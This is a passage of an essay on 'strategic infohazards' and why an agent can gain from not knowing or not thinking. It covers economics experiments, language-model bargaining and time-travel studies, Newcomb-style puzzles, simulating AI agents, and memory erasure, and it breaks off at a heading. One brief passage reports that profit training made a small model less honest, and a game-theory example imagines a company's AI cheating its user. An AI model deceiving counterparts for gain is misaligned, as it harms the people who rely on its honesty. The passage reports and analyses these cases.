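In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 120 economics students in Berlin play a similar game for five rounds against changing opponents. With 1 percent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the aggressive move in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. With a perfect signal, it rose from 15 to 17, then fell to 14, a drop that Huck and Müller attributed largely to boredom. The students were moving towards the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, so a little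 noise did not protect the followers for long.

A small fee for observing the leader's move may protect them better, at least in theory. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the move, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it couldn't observe it at all. The duopoly from the previous section is one of these games. The leader produced 6 because the follower would see this and cut back to 3. If the follower is already sure that the leader will produce 6, it has no reason to pay to look and will produce 3 anyway. But if the follower produces 3 without looking, the leader's best response is to produce 4.5, not 6. The firms end up producing 4 each, as they would if neither could see the other's output, and the follower earns 16 instead of 9 without ever paying the fee. They add that the leader's advantage returns if the players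 are less than fully rational, for example if they sometimes make mistakes.

### When the other side can predict

All the reassuring cases for an agent who learns something rely on a gap between what she knows and what others think she knows.

If the large company can reliably predict whether the small company will read the report, it can't be wrong about whether the small company is informed. The small company therefore gets 1 if it reads the report and 2 if it doesn't. Neyman's theorem remains true but doesn't apply here, because the large company's information changes whenever the small company's does.

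Not reading can be the better choice even if the forecast is imperfect. Suppose the forecast is right with probability *a*, whether or not the small company reads, and the large company simply acts on it. The expected payoff is 3 − 2*a* from reading and 2*a* from not reading, so not reading is better if *a* is above 3/4. In the card game, a similar calculation gives a threshold of 4/5. Bagwell's problem can return, however, if the large company allows for errors in the forecast. If it were certain that its rival never reads reports, it would dismiss a forecast of reading as a mistake, and the small company could read the report safely.

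Looking in secret helps Alice even less when Bob perfectly predicts her policy, because he can know how she would react without catching her looking.

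## Do people and language models gain from not knowing?

Suppose players A and B have 100 points to divide. A demands some number of points, then B does the same. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. If B sees A's demand first, A can ask for 99 and leave her to choose between 1 point and none. If she can't see it, A has to guess what she will ask for, and the obvious guess is half. B should therefore prefer not to see the demand, provided A knows that she won't.

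Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested this with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. They played 15 periods, each with a randomly chosen partner, and 100 points were worth about $3.60. In the main version, B made an irrevocable choice whether to see A's demand, and A learned her choice before making the demand. A never learned her choice in the other two versions. She made it before his demand in the second version and after his demand in the third.

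When A knew B's choice, more than 60 percent of Bs looked at first, but fewer than 15 percent did so towards the end. In the versions where A didn't know, most Bs looked throughout, 82 percent on average in the second version and 89 percent in the third. Their average earnings per period were as follows:

| | B looks | B doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| **A knows B's choice** | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| **A doesn't know, B chose first** | 33.7 | 21.4 |
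| **A doesn't know, B chose afterwards** | 34.6 | 25.9 |

Player B earned about 15 points less when she looked openly, because A players demanded 63 on average when they knew she would look and 50 when they knew she wouldn't. Looking secretly earned her about 12 points more in the second version and 9 more in the third. B players who secretly didn't look asked for about half on average, while A players asked for about 60, so their demands often added up to more than was available and both got nothing.

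Bs who looked openly still did much better than theory predicts. Few As tried to take nearly everything, and some Bs responded to a greedy demand by making a demand that left both players with nothing.

The people who kept looking may have been weaker players, which would exaggerate how much looking reduced their earnings. A fourth version avoids this problem because every B had to see A's demand. Those Bs earned 34.6 on average, while Bs who could openly refuse to look averaged about 42, even counting the periods in which they looked.

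### Why people look anyway

Poulsen suggests that people start out believing that information is good, which serves them well in most decisions, and need time to unlearn this. Bs whose choice was secret could correctly act on that belief from the start.

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, asked people to choose before they had any chance to learn. They recruited 124 people at Berkeley, most of whom stayed for a ten-round auction with two bidders. Each bidder had a valuation, the amount the item was worth to them, and made a sealed bid. The higher bidder won and kept the difference between their valuation and their bid. Bidders saw both valuations under one set of rules and only their own under the other.

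Suppose two bidders value an item at 65 and 63. If both know this, competition should push the winning bid up to about 63, leaving the winner a profit of about 2. If neither knows the other's valuation, both have reason to bid further below their own in the hope of a larger profit.

Bidders who saw both valuations made an average profit of 5.91, compared with 8.04 for those who saw only their own. Yet 72 of the 105 bidders in the results had asked for the rules that showed both (the paper's abstract gives the share as roughly half). With this request, each bidder named a sum of up to $10, which they paid if they happened to get their preferred rules and received if they got the other set.

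One possible explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. Bidders were more likely to ask for both valuations if they preferred drawing from an urn with a known mix of coloured balls to one with an unknown mix, but the correlation was only 0.23.

Experience can change such preferences. Jamison and Karlan (2005), in an earlier version of *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, ran a similar auction with 246 students in Durban. After eight rounds under one set of rules, 47 percent asked to see both valuations. Among students who then played under both sets of rules, 68 percent of those who had earned more without the extra information preferred to do without it, and 73 percent of those who had earned more with it preferred to have it. Each student was learning from a small and rather noisy sample.

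In the auctions, a bidder's rival receives the same information, so the results don't isolate the effect of the bidder's own knowledge. This is closer to turning the card face up for both players than to letting one player look. The auctions do show that people will ask for information that lowers their profits.

### Ignorance as an excuse

Ignorance can also help because other people forgive it. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011), 592 people in Cologne played a single round of a game in which a proposer offers a responder one of two options. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Option A always pays the proposer more than option B. A random draw decides whether A is better or worse than B for the responder, who always knows which.

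A responder who cared only about money would accept either option, since both pay something. When the proposer knew that option A was worse for the responder, 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept it, compared with 15 of 16 when the proposer had no way of knowing. Proposers also offered A more often when they didn't know, in 15 of 16 cases instead of 9.

In further versions, the proposer could choose whether to find out. When the responder would learn of this choice, about a quarter of proposers chose not to find out. In the cases where option A was worse for the responder, 7 of 12 responders would accept it from a proposer who had chosen ignorance, against 14 of 35 from one who had chosen to find out. In another version, half of all attempts to find out failed, so the responder couldn't tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried. There, 21 of 31 responders would accept option A from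 an ignorant proposer, against 8 of 20 from an informed one. The samples are small. The first difference could easily be chance, and the second is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Ignorance helps a proposer for a different reason than it helps B in the demand game. The responder is less inclined to punish an offer that may have been an accident, so ignorance doesn't help the proposer if the responder would have taken the money anyway. B benefits from refusing to look because A expects her to ask for half, which would work even if both players cared only about points.

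Conrads and Irlenbusch also review older bargaining experiments, which had mixed results on whether not knowing helps. In 1960, Siegel and Fouraker found that sellers who knew only their own payoffs tended to do better than buyers who knew both sides' payoffs, though the result wasn't statistically significant. Siegel and Fouraker thought the sellers' unrealistic expectations led them to demand more and concede less. In 1982, Roth and Murnighan found that bargainers made lower offers to people who didn't know how much money there was to divide.

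An experiment by Poulsen and Tan is closer to the thrown steering wheel example. A responder set the lowest offer she would accept, and in some versions the proposer could look at this minimum before making an offer. The opportunity to look was enough to make responders set higher minimums, although about a third of proposers didn't look and offered half.

### Using information without giving it away

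People who already have information may try to limit the harm it does them by hiding it. *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports tests of this in Strasbourg with zero-sum games. In one game, which 33 pairs played, the computer picked one of two payoff tables at random and told only Player 1 which it was. Under the first table, Player 1 won 10 points if he chose Top and Player 2 chose Left. Under the second, he won 10 points if he chose Bottom and Player 2 chose Right. Otherwise, Player 2 won the 10 points.

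If they play once, Player 1 should choose Top under the first table and Bottom under the second, and can expect 5 points. If they play five times with the same table, his first move under that plan shows Player 2 which table they are using. Player 2 can then keep him from winning again, so he averages 1 point a round. Choosing at random, as if he didn't know the table, would average 2.5 points a round.

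Informed players averaged 4.62 points in the single-round games, compared with 2.19 for a comparison group with no information. In the five-round games, the averages were 2.65 and 2.10 points per round. Knowing the table therefore helped even in the longer games, as theory predicts for zero-sum games.

The informed players revealed more than they should have. Player 2 picked the right reply more often than they would have if Player 1 had hidden the table well. The theoretical best for Player 1 in the five-round games was 3.07. Still, the informed players hid enough of what they knew to stay ahead, even though they couldn't ignore it completely.

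### Language models as bargainers

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same model, each sent a message and a price every round, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two. Each agent had a limit beyond which trading would lose it money, and knew either the other agent's exact limit or only the range it came from. Five models played 80 times in each of the four combinations of what the buyer and seller knew.

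The gap between the two limits is the surplus that a trade creates. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the buyer's average share of it was:

| | Seller knows buyer's limit | Seller doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer knows seller's limit** | 52% | 32% |
| **Buyer doesn't know it** | 70% | 53% |

Knowing the seller's limit lowered the buyer's share of the surplus by roughly 20 percentage points, whatever the seller knew. The effect was in the same direction for sellers and for the other four models, although one difference was only 2 percentage points. Standard bargaining theory predicts instead that the informed side takes most of the surplus.

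Uninformed agents may have done better because they opened with more aggressive offers. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. An uninformed buyer typically opened about a fifth of the way into that range, or at about $1.38. If the seller's true limit was $1.80, haggling began from a price the seller could never accept. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials or slightly more, compared with 5 to 7 percent for fully informed pairs. They later conceded more than fully informed pairs did, but still finished ahead.

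Their informed opponents made slightly softer opening offers and conceded more than when both sides were informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows a profitable deal exists may settle for it instead of pushing for a better one.

The loss probably reflects a bargaining habit more than a strategic infohazard. No agent chose to be ignorant, and an informed buyer could also have opened at $1.38. By Good's argument, much of the loss looks like a mistake by the informed agent. Some of it may still be strategic, because the instructions told informed agents that the other side was uninformed, and they may have softened their offers in response. A version of the experiment that withheld this detail would help separate the two effects.

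A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show this habit. When the researchers trained it to maximise its profit as an informed buyer, it learned to exploit what it knew. The price it paid was below the midpoint by 15 to 22 percent of the surplus when it alone knew the other side's limit, and above the midpoint by 2 to 7 percent when neither side knew. The training also made it less honest.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also finds that language models make poor use of strategic information. In its repeated games, models chose their actions best when they had the least side information about the opponent, possibly because they were reacting directly to past moves and payoffs without working out what type of opponent they faced.

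### Choosing what to read

The bargaining models could not choose what they knew. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) lets models choose what to learn, but gives them no opponent. In each of 60 short stories, a model may read some records, then travel back in time and usually make one change. Anything it has read stays true. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if someone loaded a golden dragon head onto a van. A photo taken later has a 70 percent chance of showing that nobody did. The model can go back and load the head itself, unless it has already looked at the photo and seen the head still in the hall.

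Half of the stories contain a record like this that the model should leave unread. DeepSeek Flash read it in 4 percent of episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28 percent, GPT-6 Luna in 39 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 percent and the much older GPT-4o-mini in 72 percent. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading did no such harm, and after reading a record they should have left unread, they rarely predicted that the blocked change would work. In one story, Haiku noted that acting at once would succeed 60 percent of the time. It also had the figures to calculate that reading first would cut this to 30 percent, but it still read the record.

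A one-sentence reminder that reading can make some changes impossible cut these three models' harmful reads by a third to a half. Repeating it under every record cut the rate of harmful reads to between 1 and 6 percent, and the models still read the records they needed. They could evidently work out what they would lose by looking, but often didn't consider it before they looked. Strategic ignorance also requires the agent to notice for itself that looking will change what somebody else does.

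### Better forecasters

In the demand game, A either saw on a screen whether B had chosen to look or wasn't told. None of these experiments tested an opponent who could reliably forecast whether a player would look, but Poulsen's numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose A's forecast is right with probability *a*, and he responds to it as he would to the same information on the screen. If B looks, she gets about 31 when the forecast is right and about 50 when it is wrong. If she doesn't look, she gets about 46 when it is right and about 21 when it is wrong. Not looking therefore gives her more on average when *a* is above roughly two thirds.

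The information in these experiments also came from outside, on a screen, in a prompt or in a record. B could press a button to avoid seeing the demand. If she could work out the demand by reasoning about A, pressing a button would not keep her from learning it, and A could not see on a screen whether she had.

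## How can an agent's own reasoning cost it an advantage?

A predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will ask an agent for $100 and give her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he will give her $1,000, provided he predicted that she would have paid on heads. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed heads, when the predictor asks her for the $100.

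Vladimir Nesov posed this puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with a prize of $10,000 and with heads and tails swapped. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $1,000, so it is worth $450 on average. A policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the agent had known in advance, she would gladly have signed a contract that fined her heavily for refusing, but she had no such chance. An updateful agent who has seen heads gives tails a probability of zero, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and keeps her money. The predictor can foresee this, so she would have received nothing on tails either.

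If she had to answer before seeing the coin, she would agree to pay and expect to gain $450. If she sees it first, she expects to gain nothing, so the value of seeing it is −$450. The result of the toss is a strategic infohazard for her because whether the predictor pays her depends on what she would do after learning it.

He doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose he is right with probability *a*, both when she would pay and when she would refuse. A policy of paying is then worth 500*a* − 50 dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − *a*), so paying is better if *a* is above 0.55.

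One commenter on Nesov's post, Caspian, objected that there could just as easily be a second predictor who rewards only those who would have refused to pay the first. Suppose the second predictor also gives $1,000, and the agent will meet him with probability *p* and the first predictor otherwise. Paying is then the better policy only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. Other commenters replied that the puzzle stipulates the first predictor, while the second is only a possibility. Still, the objection shows that the $450 depends on the agent's prior probability of meeting each predictor.

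### A coin she could work out for herself

The predictor could use the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he asks the agent for $100, and if it is odd, he gives her $1,000 on the same condition as before. The agent doesn't know which it is, so she considers the two equally likely. (To show that he hasn't picked an even digit on purpose, the predictor could have asked her for a random number before explaining what it was for.) A policy of paying still has an expected value of $450 under her prior.

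With enough computing power, the agent can calculate the digit herself. If she is updateful and finds that it is even, she will refuse to pay. An agent who expects to play this game therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit, even though knowing it might help her elsewhere, such as on a quiz show.

Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, define their subject as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. For example, anyone who knows what pi is has all the information needed to work out its trillionth digit, and only has to do the calculation. Probability theory normally ignores this uncertainty by assuming *logical omniscience*, the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows. A logically omniscient agent would assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to the digit being even from the start.

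Good's theorem on free information makes the same assumption. Its proof weights each possible signal by its prior probability, and a logically omniscient agent gives the true result of any calculation a probability of 1. Calculating can't help or hurt her because she learns nothing from it. The theorem in its usual form therefore doesn't show whether a real agent should think harder.

We can extend the proof to reasoning by treating the result of a calculation as a signal, like the colour of a face-down card. If we ignore the time and effort of computing, the proof still works as long as the agent's probabilities for the possible results are consistent and the payoff of each action doesn't depend on whether she will do the calculation. The predictor breaks the second condition, just as Player 2 did in the card game when she knew Player 1 had looked.

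A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but an odd digit could not have been even. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argues that this leaves the game undefined for an agent who checks the digit. If the digit is odd, the predictor must decide whether she would have paid if it had been even and she had verified this. But checking would have shown her that it was odd.

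The predictor has at least two ways around this. He can ask what she would do if somebody told her that the digit was even and she didn't check. Or, if she is a program, he can replace the part that calculates the digit with the fixed answer "even" and run the result. The second method works well when one identifiable part of the program does the calculation. It is much less clear what to replace to find out what she would do if 1 were even, and different replacements might give different forecasts. This makes the digit version a less reliable guide to what a rational agent should do. The agent still has a problem, because a predictor who uses either method will still respond to how she would use the answer.

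The game can also put an agent at odds with her better-informed successor. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an AI that can't calculate the digit but can write a program to play in its place. The program will have as much computing power as it needs, and the AI keeps the proceeds. For the AI, writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so it should write one. The program will pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI instead makes itself more powerful and remains updateful, it will refuse to pay. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) likewise concludes that an agent too "stupid" to compute the digit should agree to pay.

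### Agent simulates predictor

In these games the agent calculates a fact about mathematics. She may also be able to calculate what the predictor has done. The usual setting for this is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A highly accurate predictor fills box 1 with a large sum only if he predicts that the agent will leave box 2 behind, and box 2 always contains a small sum. With the usual amounts, the agent's payoffs are:

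| | He predicted that she would leave box 2 | He predicted that she would take both |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes only box 1** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes two arguments that both look valid but lead to opposite choices. The first is that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely predicted it and she will get only the small sum, so she should take box 1 alone. The second is that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so she should take both, which gets her $1,000 more whatever is in box 1.

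In Gary Drescher's variant, "agent simulates predictor", the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She can run through his entire reasoning and find out what he predicted before she chooses. He can't run through hers, but he can reason about her in general terms:

1. Whatever I predict, she will work it out.
2. She will then treat the contents of box 1 as settled.
3. Taking both boxes will get her $1,000 more than taking one, so she will take both.
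4. I should therefore leave box 1 empty.

She simulates this, finds that box 1 is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. His prediction was correct, and taking both boxes was the right choice given that box 1 was empty. An agent with less computing power, who couldn't work out his prediction and accepted the first of the two arguments, would have left with $1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) describes a formal version by Vladimir Slepnev in which both sides are programs that search for proofs. The agent can search proofs of any length, but only in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The predictor can search only fairly short proofs, but in ZFC, a stronger system that can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then for one that yields $1,000,000, and so on in descending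 order, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

Since the predictor's search is finite, the agent can retrace it and prove whether box 1 is full. If it is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000, from taking both boxes. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can establish this in a short proof, without retracing the agent's much longer search, so it leaves box 1 empty.

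The outcome changes if the two programs swap proof systems, so that the agent has the stronger axioms and a limit on the length of its proofs, and the predictor has Peano arithmetic and no limit. The agent can no longer retrace the predictor's search, so it doesn't know what the forecast is. But it can prove that the predictor will foresee one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. From this it can prove that taking only box 1 yields $1,000,000, and it can't prove that anything yields more, so it takes one box and gets the million.

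The first agent may not be making a mistake. According to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, this agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. The case for one-boxing also weakens as the predictor gets simpler. A single line of code that always leaves box 1 empty will be right about any agent that takes both boxes, but its output doesn't depend on the agent, so there is no reason to give up $1,000 by one-boxing. The agent's computing power puts it at a disadvantage only if the predictor would have filled box 1 for an agent that reasoned differently.

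### Working out what a rival will demand

Unlike Drescher's predictor, a rival has a stake in the outcome. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells another of Slepnev's games, which closely resembles the demand game Poulsen tested in Copenhagen. A human and an artificial agent each write down how many dollars out of 10 they want, and both get nothing if their requests total more than 10. Neither sees what the other writes, but the agent can fully simulate the human.

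The human doesn't understand how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. He writes 9, and the agent does both. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the "dumber" player wins, and compare the human's inability to predict the agent to a first-mover advantage.

The human needed to know only that the agent would predict his choice and then respond in the way that was best for itself. The agent knew everything about the human but could take only what he left. Unlike Poulsen's B, the agent has no button to hide the demand, because it learns of the demand from its own model of the human.

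An agent can also reason its way out of an advantage without fully simulating its opponent. In the game of Chicken, Alice should swerve if she thinks the chance that Bob will dare is above 1 in 19. Suppose her first estimate is 4 percent. Daring then has an expected payoff of −0.4 and swerving −0.52, so she plans to dare. While she waits, she reasons that Bob gains by seeming reckless, that he probably knows she is cautious, and that he may therefore expect her to give way. Her estimate rises to 10 percent. Daring now has an expected payoff of −1 and swerving −0.55, so she decides to swerve, although she has no new evidence about what Bob has done. If Bob can foresee that she will think it over, he can dare, and her new estimate will have been too low.

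### When simulation helps and when it hurts

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study what happens when one player can pay to simulate another. They have AI agents in mind, since anyone with an agent's source code could run it and see what the agent does. In their model, the simulator learns the other player's action and makes her best response to it. The other player can't tell whether she has simulated him.

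The first example is about trust. A saver is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the company is honest, they make $50,000 and split it evenly. If it is dishonest, it takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, she expects to be cheated and keeps her money in the bank, so neither side gains anything.

She can now spend $7,000 to test the company's AI before she decides. In one equilibrium, she still walks away. In another, the company cheats 7 percent of the time, while she runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts the company without testing. Compared with walking away, she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the test becomes cheaper, the company cheats less, but she doesn't run the test more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap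 enough simulation makes a better outcome possible for both players.

In other games, the simulator would rather not have the ability. One example has these payoffs:

| | Column player goes left | Column player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player goes up** | Row 0, column 3 | Row 1, column 2 |
| **Row player goes down** | Row 2, column 1 | Row 0, column 0 |

Without simulation, the column player goes left, because that pays her more whatever the row player does. The row player goes down, so he gets 2 and she gets 1. Suppose he can now simulate her for free. If she goes left, he will still go down and she will get 1. If she goes right, he will know and go up, and she will get 2. So she goes right, and he gets 1. His loss has two parts, as the follower's does in the duopoly: her switch to the right would have cut his payoff from 2 to 0 if he had still gone down, and going up in response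 raises it to 1.

He can choose not to simulate, but this doesn't protect him. The old outcome remains an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If there is even a slight chance that she will go right, a free simulation is better for him than going down without simulating, and once he simulates, going right is better for her. If somebody paid him a small sum to simulate, the old equilibrium would disappear. A moderate charge for simulating doesn't remove the worse equilibrium.

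The ability to simulate another player can also hurt both players. Suppose a man invites a woman to start a company that will pay each of them 100. She will keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. He won't try to guess it and steal the money, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. But if he could easily simulate her choosing the password, he would steal the money and end up with 200. She can foresee this, so she turns down the invitation, and neither makes the 100. A promise not to simulate her would do little to reassure her, since she couldn't tell whether he had kept it.

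Simulation never hurts the simulator in zero-sum games. Bassan and colleagues found the same for information in general. In Chicken, paying one driver to simulate the other leaves only the equilibrium in which the other driver dares and the simulator swerves. Whether this hurts the simulator depends, as with Alice's eyesight, on what the drivers would have done otherwise. For some payoffs it can even help the simulator, because it rules out the equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random and sometimes crash.

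The good result in the trust game depends on the saver learning exactly what the company will do. If the company decides by a random draw that the simulation can't predict, she learns only the odds, and simulation no longer helps in the simple trust game, according to *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). With the payoffs above, if the company is honest 80 percent of the time, trusting it gains her $25,000 four times in five and loses her $100,000 once in five, so on average she breaks even. A company that expected her to check the odds would be honest 80 percent of the time or barely more, since it profits from every theft. She would then have no reason to pay for the simulation, and without it she would walk away, as before.

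### Refusing free evidence

Philosophers have long argued about whether a rational agent would ever turn down free evidence, and they also disagree about it in Newcomb's problem. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, while *causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only box 1 is worth $990,000 on average to an evidential agent, and taking both boxes is worth $11,000.

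Suppose someone offers to let her look inside box 1 before she chooses. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out, once she knows what is inside, she will take both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more to her than taking only box 1. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left box 1 empty. She can therefore expect only $11,000 if she looks, so she declines. By her own reckoning, she should pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut.

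Causal theorists consider this absurd. A friend who could see into box 1 and wanted her to be as rich as possible would advise her to take both boxes, whether box 1 was full or empty. She already knows this, so by refusing to look she is avoiding advice she could give herself. Looking also can't change what is in the box. A causal agent would take both boxes whether or not she looked, so looking would be worth nothing to her and she would have no reason to refuse.

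The two sides also interpret the conditions of Good's theorem differently. Ahmed and Salow require that looking not change the agent's situation, and opening the box meets this condition because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. But for the evidential agent, deciding to look is strong evidence that the box is empty. The probability of each signal therefore differs between the two formulas that the proof compares, so the proof fails for her.

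Evidential agents can reply that they end up richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a version in which both boxes are transparent, and holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that most people who do so leave with $1,000, while nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with $1 million. So the dispute is over whether the poorer agent reasoned badly or merely met a predictor who rewards bad reasoning. She loses the same amount either way. The causal agent loses nothing by looking only because she was going to take both boxes anyway, and so could expect just $11,000 before she looked.

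Refusing to look works for the evidential agent as long as opening the box is her only way to learn what is in it. If she can simulate the predictor, as in Drescher's variant, she can work out the contents with the box shut, so she would also have to avoid that reasoning.

### Choosing what not to think about

An agent can sometimes recognize that a calculation would hurt her in time to avoid finishing it. If she expects the predictor to ask about the trillionth digit of pi, she can see that knowing the digit would hurt her without learning anything about it. She can work this out quickly, while calculating the digit takes a long time, so she has plenty of time to stop.

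Alice has a harder time with Bob. To judge whether thinking about him would hurt her, she has to predict what he will do if she thinks about him and if she doesn't. That already involves thinking about him, and it may be enough to push her estimate above 1 in 19. She could first ask whether making the prediction is safe, but she would need some idea of Bob to answer that too.

The difficulty also arises without a rival. An agent can treat each possible thought as an action and choose the one with the highest expected payoff. But a thought can have endless consequences, so she must decide which to consider, and that decision is another choice about what to think. If she evaluated every such choice first, she would never begin. At some point she has to follow a rule of thumb she hasn't evaluated for the case at hand.

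One natural rule for an agent is to think about whatever is most likely to change her action. This makes sense for a lone agent, since by Good's theorem a signal that can't change her action is useless. Against a rival, the rule can harm her, because it directs her to think about his likely demand, which would change her action. A rival who knows her rule can even choose what she thinks about. He might announce that he will cooperate only if a certain calculation has a certain result. Her rule then requires her to do the calculation, because the result now matters to her, and he may have picked it because doing it harms her.

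An agent could do better by occasionally reviewing which kinds of question tend to be dangerous and avoiding those. Constant reminders worked in Zhang's time-travel stories, but somebody else had written the reminders and no opponent could adapt to them. An agent on her own has to identify the dangerous questions early enough to avoid them. She could also decide what to do before thinking about her rival, though a rival with the same idea will be trying to decide first. If Alice makes it a rule never to consider what Bob will do, her estimate stays at 4 percent and she dares, even if she could have worked out with a moment's thought that he was certain to go straight.

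## Why does erasing the memory not simply undo the harm?

Suppose Alice has seen Bob's steering wheel land on the road, and she has a pill that removes the last minute from her memory. Before she looked, she put the chance that Bob would go straight at 4 percent, which is low enough for her to go straight too. She takes the pill, her estimate returns to 4 percent, and she goes straight. Bob can't turn, so she gets −10 instead of the −1 she would have got by swerving.

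The pill restores Alice's old beliefs, but by the time she can forget, Bob has already taken the wheel off his car because he expected her to give way. Forgetting then only takes away the information that helped her make the best of it. For the same reason, the follower in the duopoly and the defender with an adviser each lose a further point if they forget after their rivals have adjusted.

So forgetting can help Alice only if Bob foresees it. If he were sure that, before deciding what to do, she would erase any memory of him throwing out his steering wheel, throwing it out would be as pointless as if she were blindfolded.

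### Forgetting that nobody sees

In the card game, suppose Player 1 looks at the card openly and then forgets its colour without telling anyone. Player 2 saw him look, so she copies his guess, and each of them gets 2, which is what he would have got if he had remembered the colour. The same is true if she only suspects that he looked, as long as her suspicion is above the threshold of 1/3.

If Player 2 doesn't suspect that Player 1 has looked, forgetting lowers his score by 3 points on average, because he loses the benefit of his secret. This is Neyman's theorem in reverse: a player can't gain by losing information when nobody else's information changes. To get back to 3 points after looking openly, Player 1 has to convince Player 2 that he has forgotten. Saying so isn't enough, because if she believed him, he would score more by lying.

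### A gap that gives the news away

Suppose Alice takes her memory-erasing pill whenever she sees that Bob's wheel is gone, and keeps her memory whenever it is still in place. If she then finds a minute missing from her memory, she can work out that Bob's wheel must have been gone, and she swerves. Forgetting the pill as well wouldn't help, because she would notice that she had no memory of an intact wheel.

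She could make a missing minute weaker evidence of bad news by sometimes erasing good news too. Suppose she always takes the pill after seeing that the wheel is gone, and takes it half the time after seeing it in place. Starting from 4 percent, a missing minute raises her estimate that the wheel is gone to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 8 percent. That is above 1 in 19, so she still swerves. To dare, she would have to erase good news more than three quarters of the time. If she always erased it, a missing minute would leave her estimate at 4 percent.

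Outsiders can also infer what was erased. Suppose a firm tests a product that is equally likely to score 1, 2 or 3, and deletes any score it would rather not show. If it deletes both 1s and 2s, customers who find no score expect an average of 1.5, so a firm with a 2 does better to show it. The firm then deletes only 1s, and customers treat a missing score as a 1. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) cite classic results of this kind by Grossman and Milgrom, which assume that nobody can take back information they have disclosed. They suggest that firms might disclose differently if the audience could delete what it had seen.

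### Not wanting to forget

Two colleagues know that exactly one of them will lose their job, and each is equally likely to. Full pay is worth 10 to either, half pay 8, and no pay 0. If they agree now to share the remaining pay, each gets 8 for certain, compared with an average of 5 if they don't.

Before they sign, one of them finds out who will lose their job, and the other knows that she has found out. If her job is safe, sharing would cut her payoff from 10 to 8, so she refuses. If she still wants to share, her colleague infers that his job is safe, and he refuses. Either way, they reach no agreement. Finding out therefore lowers her expected payoff, calculated before she knows whose job is safe, from 8 to 5, which makes the news a strategic infohazard for her.

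A pill that provably erased the news would make the agreement possible again. But if she has learned that her job is safe, she doesn't want the pill, because she knows she would lose from the agreement, and forgetting would leave her 2 worse off. She would want the pill only if she were the one losing her job, and her colleague could infer that from seeing her take it.

Alice has a similar reason to refuse. Once the wheel is on the road, taking her pill would lower her payoff from −1 to −10, so Bob can safely assume she won't. And in counterfactual mugging, an agent who has already seen heads gains nothing from a policy that benefits it only on tails.

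The colleagues would have to arrange the erasure, and a way to enforce it, before either of them learned anything. But if they can bind themselves to take a pill that erases the memory, they can often bind themselves to share their pay instead, which makes the pill unnecessary. Erasure is useful mainly when an agent can't commit to an action but can commit to losing the information that would tempt it to act differently.

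### Facts that come back

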